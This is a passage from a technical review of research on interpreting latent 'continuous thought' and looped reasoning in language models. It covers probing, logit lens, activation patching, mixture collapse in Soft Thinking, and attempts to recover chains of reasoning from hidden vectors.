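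The destination that appears in every thought here, whatever the intermediate steps, seems to be the finished answer. Anyone looking for objectives in such vectors could mistake it for one, because an objective would be expected to appear in the same way.

On 17 of 500 test puzzles, however, the Coconut model answered correctly only with its thoughts. On those puzzles the target had only about 25% to 35% of the probability among the nodes, so the thoughts may help with the few puzzles that the model can't solve while reading them.

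The results were very different for small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, in which each node is a single token. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. The logit lens showed that in the intermediate thoughts, the correct next node had the most probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share, and the target dominated only later. This held even when the researchers first trained the model on written steps.

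The model's score of 13.8% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, probably because it could output any node. It had been trained to output the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it probably outputs a node near the start, which counts as wrong. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared only the two candidates, so random guessing would still have scored about 50%.

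The drop of 81 points therefore overstates what the thoughts contribute. If the from-scratch model had been limited to the two candidates, guessing between them would have lowered its accuracy by only about 45 points. The drop also varies between training runs. Over three runs, the two-layer model averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without.

The thoughts are necessary in this model, and they contain several candidates, but this doesn't show whether the model needs any candidate besides the correct one. Removing a whole thought deletes the correct next node along with the other candidates, so a model that used only the correct node would fail just as badly. Testing whether the others are needed would require deleting only them, on puzzles where the correct path runs through a node that did not look best at first.

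### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then asked what allows a model trained from scratch to use its continuous thoughts. They trained models of about 15 million parameters each, making the deeper ones narrower, and averaged the figures over three runs.

| Layers | Vector width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
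| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The wide, shallow models did best and depended most on their continuous thoughts. The 12-layer model gained only 2.4 points from them. Extra layers did not make up for very narrow vectors. At widths of 64 or less, no model with up to 12 layers scored above 68.3%.

This fits the idea that a thought needs enough dimensions to hold many nodes at once. But the graphs have only about 28 nodes, and a two-layer model scored just 75.4% with 256 dimensions and 91.6% with 384. One reason may be that the network needs dimensions for more than the set of nodes. In Zhu and Hao's construction, the source and target of each edge occupy separate parts of the vector.

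The effect of depth is harder to judge from the table, because deep models are harder to train from scratch. Zhu and colleagues' 12-layer model solved nearly every puzzle once they trained it longer at a lower learning rate. The 8- and 12-layer models here might improve in the same way, but nobody knows whether they would then rely on their continuous thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue against the explanation that fine-tuned models take the shortcut because they have enough layers to do without thoughts. In one set of runs at full width, a 12-layer model trained from scratch, as deep and wide as GPT-2, scored 91.2% with its thoughts and 34.1% without them. But when they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the averages were 71.7% and 54.4%, and the gap varied enormously between runs. Depth may well make the shortcut possible, while pretraining makes a model more likely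 to learn it.

### Mixtures that collapse

Another way to put several candidates into one vector is to mix them by hand. Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training, feeds back an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

If the model gives "market" a probability of 0.6 and "bridge" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "market" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "bridge". In principle, the model could then follow both continuations at once.

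When a model is given a mixture of tokens, it seems to follow mostly the likeliest one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared the model's prediction after a mixture with its predictions after each of the two likeliest tokens alone. Over nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the mixture usually gave almost the same prediction as the top token, and often a completely different one from the second. They also mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at points where the tokens led in different directions, and used the logit lens to follow both paths through the layers. Words from both paths appeared in the first two or three layers, but then the path with the larger weight took over and the other faded.

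Because the winning token also determines the next mixture, the model follows its single most likely path. Across eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking scored 2 to 6 points lower on average than ordinary sampling in the three models tested. Wu and colleagues improved it by adding random noise to the mixture weights. Noise can help by occasionally letting a different token win, so the improvement doesn't mean the model began to explore paths in parallel.

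Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made a similar comparison in QwQ-32B. Every 50 steps, they replaced the mixture with its top token and measured how much the hidden vectors changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This is partly because the mixtures were already close to a single token, with about as much uncertainty as a 96-to-4 split. When the model was less certain, it was usually about prepositions or punctuation. But mixtures of 3, 10 or 15 equally weighted tokens also collapsed by the middle layers.

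They trace the collapse to pretraining on next-token prediction, where a model receives only one token at each position and is rewarded for committing to one continuation. To test this, they fed equal mixtures of random tokens to copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in its training. Early in training, the output after a mixture was spread over nearly the whole vocabulary, and it became steadily more concentrated as training went on. The last-layer collapse also persisted in GPT-2 after Coconut fine-tuning.

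The timing fits, but the measure is crude. An untrained network spreads its output over the whole vocabulary for any input, even a single token, so a spread-out output doesn't show that the network preserved the mixture.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, used a better measure. He mixed the embeddings of three words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", with half the weight on the first, and asked the model what colour the result was. A model that preserved the mixture would give "red" a probability of 50%. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, it gave 99.5%. For mixtures of two words, he then measured how far the hidden vector h(w) lay along the line between the vectors for the two words alone:

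$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w) - h(0),\; h(1) - h(0) \rangle}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}$$

If the network preserves the mixture, α(w) equals w. Backour turned this into a score that is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a network that switches from one word to the other at the halfway point. He computed it for eight models and for untrained copies of each. The untrained copies scored higher every time, so training does make models worse at preserving mixtures. Larger models also preserve mixtures less well. In the Qwen3.5 family, the trained models' score fell from 0.632 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.130 at 27 billion, while the untrained copies' score fell from 0.818 to 0.611.

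He also showed that Soft Thinking would lose its mixtures even in a network that preserved them perfectly. Take two tokens, A and B, and let u be the weight on A minus the weight on B. Turning the mixed logits into probabilities and feeding them back gives

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b_t + L_t\, u_t}{2}\right)$$

Here L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B, and b is any preference the two have in common. When b is zero, an uneven mixture moves toward a single token if L is above 2 and toward 50–50 if L is below 2. At L = 4, a 60–40 mixture becomes 69–31, then 82–18, 93–7 and 97–3. At L = 1, it becomes 55–45, then 52–48 and 51–49, and it soon becomes impossible to tell which token had been ahead. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L was mostly above 2. Raising the temperature of the feedback lowers L, but this only replaces the collapse onto one token with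 a drift toward 50–50. Backour proves that a correction preserving K candidates may need at least K − 1 context-dependent numbers if the context can shift the candidates' proportions independently.

Coconut avoids this feedback loop because it passes the hidden vector to the next step without converting it to probabilities. It can also learn its own way of storing candidates, while Soft Thinking gives a model inputs it never saw in training. The collapse of hand-made mixtures is therefore a reason to doubt Soft Thinking, but only indirect evidence about trained thoughts.

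### An audit of latent representations

*Formalizing Latent Thoughts*, an audit by Seddik and Fard, tested 21 candidate representations from five language models on 23 reasoning tasks. The candidates included the hidden state at the end of the prompt, Soft Thinking mixtures and hidden vectors fed back as in Coconut, but none of the models had been trained to use them. A classifier given these vectors could tell which of two tasks a question came from with 95% to 99% accuracy. When it had to tell apart two questions from the same task, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. This second test was hard even for the reference, an embedding of the model's actual output, but the reference still reached 63% to 73%.

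In the current version of the study, Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, changed the tests and added three trained methods: CODI, CoLaR and SIM-CoT, which also trains each thought to match a written step. One test replaces a stretch of written reasoning with the thought T and measures how much the model's later predictions change:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

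KL is the average difference from the predictions the model makes with the written reasoning in place, and the empty set stands for leaving the reasoning out. R is 1 if the thought replaces the text perfectly and 0 if it does no better than leaving the reasoning out. The controls were a random vector and the thought from a different question.

The untrained methods recovered little of the written reasoning, and a thought from another question worked about as well as the right one. They also separated questions no better than a plain embedding of the question. So the earlier finding, that the vectors identify the task but not the question, holds for models that were not trained to reason with continuous thoughts. On GSM8K problems, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning and beat both controls. CoLaR failed this test, but all three trained methods separated questions better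 than the plain embedding. The result for CODI agrees with the averaging test above, where its math accuracy fell sharply when the thoughts were no longer specific to the problem.

### What becomes of the parallel search

None of this contradicts the superposition theorem. Zhu and Hao proved that a two-layer transformer can search in parallel with its thoughts, not that every model trained on such puzzles will do so or that a deeper model needs to. A two-layer network can follow only a short stretch of the path in one pass, so on a four-step puzzle it has to carry intermediate results forward, and training from scratch seems to produce vectors much like those in the proof. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and ProsQA puzzles take three to six steps, so it may be able to follow the whole path while it reads the question. When it can, the staged training does not require it to do any of the search in its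 thoughts.

If that is right, fine-tuned models might depend on their thoughts for puzzles too long to solve in a single pass. The math results are consistent with this, since the models do depend on their thoughts on GSM8k-Aug. ProsQA would then be too easy to show what a fine-tuned model's thoughts can do, although Hao and colleagues designed it to be hard.

Even if removal experiments show that a model doesn't need its thoughts, it may still use them when it has them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe grant that their models might perform some kind of search when their reasoning isn't cut short. If a network has two routes to the answer and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the answer, even if the network had been using that route.

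Averaging the thoughts does not fully answer this, because an average thought may contain no answer, leaving the model to get it by the other route. A stricter test would give the model thoughts that point to the wrong answer, by copying them from a puzzle with the same graph and the same two candidates but a different starting node and a different correct answer. If the model's answer then matched the copied thoughts, the model would be using vectors that it could do without.

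Dilgren and Wiegreffe also raise the possibility that the search happens while the model processes the prompt. The frontier would then be in the hidden vectors for the words of the question, and a researcher who decoded only the continuous thoughts would miss the search because it had already finished.

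## 2026: recovering a whole chain of reasoning

On math problems, fine-tuned models do depend on their continuous thoughts, and the 2025 experiments on CODI had already found two intermediate values in them. A whole chain of reasoning includes every intermediate value and the operation that leads from each to the next. In 2026, researchers tried to recover such chains, first by checking the thoughts against a known solution and then without one. They mostly succeeded on problems with two or three steps and recovered less as the chains got longer.

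### One value in the thoughts, one input outside them

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026), Liang and Pan trained small CODI models on a task with only one correct chain. Each problem is a list of inputs x, and a running state s starts at the first input and changes with each one after it:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the state starts at 3 and becomes 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next update gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves the answer, 16. The only intermediate value is 13. Since the problem takes two updates, Liang and Pan call it a two-hop task.

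This task also makes linear probes more trustworthy. A linear map generally can't multiply two copied inputs and take a remainder, so if a probe finds 13, the model has probably computed it.

Their main model had three layers and produced six thoughts. Under the logit lens, the middle state had an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at each thought, compared with 0.02 for guessing among 50 values. A linear probe could already read the middle state at the marker that opens the thinking, and it remained almost perfectly accurate through all six thoughts.

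A probe could not recover the last input, 5 in the example, from the thoughts, but it could at the answer marker about 85% of the time. Several attention heads at that marker also attended directly to the 5 in the question. The model apparently combines 13 with 5 only when it is about to answer.

Activation patching supports this account. Liang and Pan doubled one input, which changed the answer, and then copied in one vector at a time from the original run. Doubling the 4 changed the middle state to 25 and the answer to 26. Copying the vector at the start marker, after the second layer, always restored the original answer. Copying the first thought restored it about 80% of the time and the second about 70%, but later thoughts never did. Doubling the 5 instead changed the answer to 31. Copying the vector at the answer marker then always restored the original answer, 16, but copying a thought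 never did. The thoughts therefore didn't hold the finished answer, because copying them would have carried it over.

In another test, the researchers swapped vectors between problems that had the same last input but different middle states. The model gave the other problem's answer 90% of the time after a swap at the start marker, 80% at the first thought and 72% at the second, but under 1% at the fifth. Yet the later thoughts contain usable copies of the middle state. When the answer marker could attend only to the question and one thought, accuracy was 97% with the second thought, 94% with the third and 80% with the fourth.

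The two results are compatible because the model recomputes every later thought after a swap. An early swap therefore changes every copy of the value, while a late one leaves the earlier copies for the answer marker to read. Swapping shows where the value enters the chain, but a vector may still hold the value even if swapping it doesn't change the answer.

### Longer chains lose their beginnings

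In three-hop problems, both intermediate states were usually readable. The first appeared in the early thoughts and the second near the marker that ends the thinking. In some training runs, only the second appeared.

In problems with four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate state was readable, and sometimes the last two. In a five-hop problem, the fourth state appeared in the early thoughts and the fifth towards the end. At 31 hops, 28 or 29 of the 30 intermediate states could not be read. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts or using up to seven layers did not reliably make the readable chain longer. Anyone monitoring such a model would see a nearly finished result but almost none of the steps that led to it.

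When Liang and Pan changed the modulus from 50 to the prime number 41, even the last state disappeared. They explain this by whether an update merges states. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 31, and no later step can tell them apart. In general, the update merges states in groups of size

$$d = \gcd(x_t, m)$$

where m is the modulus and gcd is the largest number that divides both. A prime modulus shares no factor with any allowed input, so d is always 1. Each update is then one-to-one, and every earlier input continues to affect the answer. A composite modulus allows many-to-one updates, after which the model can safely forget some of what came before.

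The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems with up to 32 inputs, for three-layer models trained in three ways.

| Modulus | Written steps | Answers only | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100.0 | 45.6 | 91.1 |
| 45 = 3 × 3 × 5 | 100.0 | 39.9 | 67.1 |
| 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 | 100.0 | 35.7 | 66.4 |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 44.0 |
| 44 = 2 × 2 × 11 | 97.3 | 18.4 | 34.2 |
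| 49 = 7 × 7 | 100.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 93.6 | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

The decline is gradual, which supports the explanation better than a simple split between prime and composite would. The number 46 is composite, but nearly all its many-to-one updates merge states only in pairs. An update erases the state's remainder after division by 23 only when the input is 23, so most of the early information survives. CODI therefore does little better with 46 than with a prime.

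Forgetting doesn't fully explain why the early states disappear at four hops, though. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge states, but 20 of those merge them only in pairs. The first input can stop mattering completely only after a later input is divisible by 5. In a four-hop problem, the chance that none of the four later inputs is divisible by 5 is (40/49)⁴, or 44%. In those problems, the answer still depends on the first input, but the early states are no longer readable. The model may skip some states or compute them in a form that neither a lens nor a linear probe can read.

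Liang and Pan also found that the point at which the chain stops being readable depends on the difficulty of the task. They replaced the arithmetic with eight fixed lookup tables over 50 states and varied how many of the tables were one-to-one. On five-hop problems, the whole chain was readable when no tables were one-to-one, only the late part when some were, and none of it when all were. On problems of up to four hops, all the intermediate states were readable even when every table was one-to-one. With the prime modulus, by contrast, the chain could not be fully read even at two hops.

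CODI's late states stayed readable without the penalty for differing from the teacher, but became unreadable when the teacher's task of writing out the steps was also removed. Shen and colleagues had likewise found that CODI's thoughts became unreadable when the student never learned to write out the steps. An ordinary three-layer transformer, trained only on answers and without any thoughts, also had a complete readable chain on a five-hop task, with each state appearing at the next input in the question, but the chain disappeared in a five-layer version.

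### Searching for a known solution

Word problems are harder to check because they often have several valid solutions and the same number can appear more than once. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search for a complete gold trace. They used only GSM8k-Aug, the math problem set, because their models could solve logic puzzles without the continuous thoughts.

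The backtracking search starts from the answer and works backwards. At each position it takes the ten most likely words under the logit lens. It looks at earlier positions for the numbers used in the last step, then for the numbers that produced those, until it has found the entire trace. Each number must appear before the result it helps to produce. The search ignores operators such as plus and minus signs, which rarely appear in the thoughts.

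In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps to find her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the first vector's list included 3 and 10, and 30 was at the top of the second vector's list. The fourth vector's list included 5 and 8, and 40 was at the top of the fifth's. The thoughts contained the inputs to each multiplication as well as its result.

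How often the search succeeds depends heavily on what counts as success. For this model, it found the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems, and some valid trace in 65% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative solutions. The rate rose to 93% when numbers from the question didn't have to appear in the thoughts. For the other three models (Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama), the rate was 65% to 71% under this looser rule and only 8% to 17% without it. Those models' thoughts usually contain the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

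The more generous count can make a match fairly easy. When the model is correct, the final answer is always present, and a two-step problem has only one other result. With question numbers allowed, the search only has to find that one number somewhere in seven lists of ten words.

As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. The search found at least one of these in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when numbers from the question were allowed. But the search rejects any trace whose final answer isn't among the top ten words at the answer position, and the answer to an unrelated problem usually isn't. Many of the control traces were probably rejected for this reason, before the search examined the thoughts. A stricter control would use false chains that end in the right answer.

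The search also succeeded less often on longer problems. Its success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with CODI on GPT-2. Some decline is inevitable because a longer solution needs more matches. But if CODI had an 85% chance of showing each intermediate result, independently of the others, all four results in a five-step problem would appear 52% of the time. The actual rate was only 20%, so individual results seem to become harder to find in longer chains.

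Some failures come from the search itself. In a problem about crabs, the model seems to have merged two additions into one, a valid shortcut that none of the listed solutions included. In another problem, the gold trace had 30% as 30/100, but the thoughts showed only 30.

Finding a correct trace doesn't show that the model followed it, because the search still found one 24% to 36% of the time when the model's answer was wrong. In one such case, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the problem is to find how much she had at the start. The model computed 5 × 8 = 40 and added it to 100, answering 140. The correct answer, 60, was lower on its list.

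### Finding a chain without the solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace. It assumes that the top number at each position is the result of a step, and lists the ways to produce that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These can come from the question, earlier results or a nearby earlier position. To choose among the candidate operations, the method changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the decoded result changes as the candidate operation would. Finally, it connects the steps by working backwards from the model's answer.

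In one example, CODI on Llama is given a word problem. Ali has 22 medals, his friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The task is to find the total number awarded. The top number at the third vector is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 would give | 22 − 5 would give | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
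| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The decoded number follows 22 − 5 every time. In the same way, the method finds 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector and 39 × 10 = 390, the correct solution, at the answer.

However, 39 was also the top number at the second vector, before 17 had appeared. The method could not explain 39 there, because nothing available at that point produced it. The model may have computed both numbers while reading the question. Forward chaining recovers a plausible set of steps, but they may become readable in a different order from the one in which the model computed them.

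Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the method on 460 problems in which every number was a single token and no number occurred twice. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete verified chain 93% of the time when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass at least two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative because a wrong step can easily pass one test, as 5 + 22 − 10 passed the first test in the medals problem.

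The method found verified chains up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers than for right ones, so a missing chain might be a sign that an answer is unreliable. Some of the difference may reflect difficulty, since longer problems are probably harder to answer and to decode. Comparing right and wrong answers to problems with the same number of steps would help show how much.

CODI's results differed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, but Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama. The averaging test had shown that Coconut depended much less on its thoughts with Llama than with GPT-2. This is one likely reason for the drop, because the thoughts would contain less of the chain if the model did most of its computation outside them.

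Dilgren and Wiegreffe found these chains but do not claim that the models use them. The tests change the question, which changes everything the model computes from it, so a number that the model calculated and then ignored would also pass. To show that the model uses a number, researchers have to change the thought itself, as in the 2025 experiment that replaced intermediate values in CODI.

Forward chaining still comes closer than the earlier methods to finding a chain without knowing the answer. The researcher needs to know only what kind of steps to expect, which in arithmetic are four operations on numbers that mostly come from the question. The method would have trouble with logic puzzles, where many steps have the same result, "true" or "false". It also can't verify a step that depends only on the model's general knowledge, because nothing in the question can be changed to test it.

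### How influence moves between thoughts

A list of decoded steps doesn't show which thoughts affect which others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied these effects by replacing one thought at a time with zeros and letting the model recompute the rest. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3 4B.

On GSM8k, deleting a single thought changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers in several models, and more in some. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Deleting a middle thought often had the largest effect. Coconut's answers changed more than CODI's on the same base model, and answers from larger base models changed less. Deleting a thought meant replacing it with a vector of zeros, which is unlike anything the model normally receives, but replacing it with an average or random noise produced similar patterns across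 the thoughts in the CODI version of Llama.

To trace the influence from thought t to a later thought s, Li and colleagues stopped the reasoning at s and measured how much deleting t had changed the model's predictions for the tokens of the correct answer:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(s)} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{without } t}\right)\right]$$

KL measures the difference between the two predictions, and the average is over problems. In models that wrote out their steps, at least 60% of the total influence went from one step to the next. In latent models, much more of it skipped intermediate thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last.

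The readable numbers in consecutive thoughts therefore don't necessarily form a chain in which each thought builds on the previous one. But W detects only changes that affect the answer. If deleting a thought changed 17 to 18 in the next one without yet affecting the predicted answer, W would show no influence between them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether both possible answers remain available in the thoughts, using yes-or-no questions that the same model answered both ways on repeated attempts. At each thought, they measured the probability of the less likely answer. When they scored the answers in the model's usual answer format, one answer dominated from the start, but a separate probe of the thoughts gave both answers substantial support until the last thought. They interpret this to mean that the model leans towards one answer early but keeps the alternative available. However,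 a probe that finds no information about the answer would also give each about 50%, so a high value could just as well mean that the thought didn't yet favour either answer.

### Editing thoughts at run time

If the thoughts contain steps that the model uses, it should be possible to improve the model's answers by editing the thoughts. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most earlier work used smaller models.

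They first trained a linear map from the thoughts to the hidden vectors at the end of the corresponding written steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors by 0.61. When they decoded the thoughts directly into words, the top word matched the written step 38% of the time. They conclude that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the steps. The similarity supports the claim that the thoughts are compressed versions, but to show that they are faithful, the researchers would also need to show that the model uses the matching content.

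At run time, they used the map to turn the final thoughts partway towards the vectors that written reasoning would have produced. This raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points on three sets of math problems and one set of commonsense questions. Across all their methods, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. Every combination of model and task improved, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, on GSM8k's 1,319 test problems, a one-point gain is only about 13 more correct answers.

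One of these methods moves an early thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. In the causal tests, this changed 24.1% of answers, which shows that early thoughts can influence the output. But choosing the direction appears to require the correct answer, which nobody has when using a model in practice. The gains from the map are better evidence that someone could improve a model's reasoning without knowing the answer.

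Chang and colleagues call the early thoughts "causal hubs", partly because of what happened when they cut the sequence short. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first reduced this to 8.7%, so the first thought accounts for 2 percentage points. If the models had six thoughts, as Coconut and CODI models usually do, an equal share for each would be 1.8 points, so the first thought's role was hardly disproportionate.

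They also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts between problems to see whether a "reasoning plan" would carry over. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they transplanted written steps. They emphasize a second measure, the share of cases that moved towards the other problem's answer, which was 48.3% for thoughts and 30.0% for written steps. If this is a share of the changed answers, transplanting thoughts moved about 1.2% of all problems towards the other answer, and transplanting written steps moved 28.5%. If it counts any shift in probability, however small, 48.3% is close to the 50% expected by chance. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that the thoughts carried a plan.

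### Thoughts as a path

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, did not decode the thoughts at all. In this July study, they treated the six thoughts as points on a path and measured its shape, using GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on all 8,792 problems in GSM8k, including the training problems. Their main measure compares the lengths of consecutive moves:

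$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here z is the thought at each step. If one move has length 10 and the next has length 5, λ is −0.69, and if the lengths are reversed, it is +0.69. CODI's λ was negative throughout, so its moves kept getting shorter. Coconut's λ spiked at the third step. SIM-CoT training, which matches each thought to a written step, made CODI's moves shrink faster and removed Coconut's spike.

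Duraipandian and colleagues interpret this as CODI settling on a solution while Coconut explores several. But they report that Coconut's move from the second thought to the third is unusually short. A normal move after a short one makes λ positive whether or not the model is exploring, so the apparent exploration at step three may be only a return to moves of normal length. They acknowledge that causal tests would be needed to connect these patterns to reasoning.

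It is also hard to tell from a path whether the model will answer correctly. In plots of the main directions of variation, the paths for right and wrong answers were nearly the same, and position along the path mostly reflected how far the reasoning had got. The paper is inconsistent about path length. Its discussion associates shorter paths with correct answers in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

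### Whether early or late thoughts matter most

The studies that intervened on thoughts disagree about which ones have the most effect, but they differed in their models, tasks and interventions.

| Study | Models | Task | Intervention | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 research sprint | CODI, Llama 1B | Word problems with three steps | Replace a vector with an average | Third and fifth vectors |
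| Liang and Pan | CODI, three layers | Modular arithmetic with two steps | Copy or swap a vector | Start marker and first two thoughts |
| Li and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, up to 4B | GSM8k | Set one thought to zero | Often a middle thought |
| Chang and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, 3B to 8B | Mainly math problems | Cut the sequence short; edit a thought | Early thoughts |

The number of intermediate values probably explains much of the disagreement. A two-hop problem has only one, which Liang and Pan's model had already computed at the start marker. The sprint's problems had two, which the model placed in its third and fifth vectors. GSM8k mixes problems of different lengths, so an average over them could easily peak in the middle.

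The interventions are also biased toward different positions. A change to an early thought can spread through all the later ones, while a change to a late thought leaves earlier copies of the same value in place. Cutting the sequence short always removes the late thoughts first, so it can't show what the model would do with only the late thoughts.

A direct test would use one model on problems with two to five steps and replace each intermediate value in turn. If the sensitive positions moved later as the problems got longer, the model would be laying out its steps in order. If the positions stayed the same, each thought would have the same role in every problem.

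## 2025–2026: models that loop their layers

A continuous-thought model produces a sequence of vectors and keeps them in context, so later thoughts can still read earlier ones through attention. A looped model instead rewrites the same vectors on every pass. If its first pass through the courier problem produced the 10 minutes to the market and its second produced the 25 minutes to the station, the 25 could replace the 10. Researchers can save a copy of the state after each pass, but the copies are all versions of one vector, and nothing marks where one reasoning step ends and the next begins.

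### Two lenses that disagree about Huginn

In July 2025, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reported a search for intermediate results in Huginn. The researchers told the model to give only the answer and ran 16 passes per token, or 68 blocks when unrolled. They read the output of each block, including the four recurrent ones, R1 to R4, with the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens sends the state through the coda before decoding it.

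On 100 arithmetic questions, the two lenses gave nearly opposite results. Under the logit lens, R1, R2 and R3 mostly showed numbers, but R4 showed words like "friendships" and "impulse". Under the coda lens, R4 showed the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2, while R1 showed "answer" and "clarification". Anyone who examined R4 with only the logit lens would have concluded that the model was not representing numbers.

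R4 is the only recurrent block whose output the coda receives, so it makes sense that the coda can read R4 and not R1. The paper suggests that R4 differs from the other blocks because its output has to work for both the coda and the next pass. It is less obvious why the logit lens works on the first three blocks, since the output matrix is never applied to their outputs during training.

The test for intermediate results used problems like 2 × 3 + 1, where the model should need a 6 before it can get to 7. Huginn solved only 19% of the 2,000 problems. The researchers kept 67 of the solved problems, in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits, and tracked how highly each number ranked after every pass. Both numbers rose together in the first few passes, with the answer ahead, whereas a model working in steps should have raised the intermediate result first.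 In most examples the two switched order around the sixth pass, which the paper doesn't explain.

The test used the word "the" as its comparison token. A model that merely expects a digit would rank 6 far above "the" without having computed it, so digits that play no part in the problem would have been a better baseline. The test found no sequence of steps, but we can't tell from it whether Huginn computed the 6 at all.

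Huginn may have had little hidden reasoning for researchers to find. On GSM8K word problems without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes through its looped layers to 4.9% with 32, and 256 passes gave no further gain. With written steps, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

### Layers that settle into a cycle

A lens that works on one block and fails on the next, pass after pass, suggests that each block has its own stable way of representing information. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues found something similar in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (April 2026). They ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value after 128 passes. The outputs soon stopped changing in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loop some of its layers, but they kept drifting in Ouro,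 which loops all its layers.

Where the outputs settle, each layer settles at a different point. Suppose the loop has k layers, B₁ to B_k, and a full pass leaves the state x* unchanged. Then

$$x_1^* = B_1(x^*), \quad x_2^* = B_2(x_1^*), \quad \dots, \quad x_k^* = B_k(x_{k-1}^*) = x^*$$

and every later pass goes through the same k points in the same order. Blayney and colleagues call these cyclic fixed points. They also prove that a layer's attention pattern must stop changing as its input does.

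Much of this stability comes from feeding the prompt back in on every pass. Leaving out the nonlinear part, one pass is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e$$

where e is the encoded prompt. The old state fades if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. For the converted Llama it is 0.48, so after eight passes less than 1% of an initial disturbance should remain. Without the prompt input, A is the identity matrix and nothing fades. The formula does not strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the state as they go. In small models where Blayney and colleagues set the radius themselves, a value of 0.25 kept predictions stable far beyond the number of passes used in training, and a value of 1 did not.

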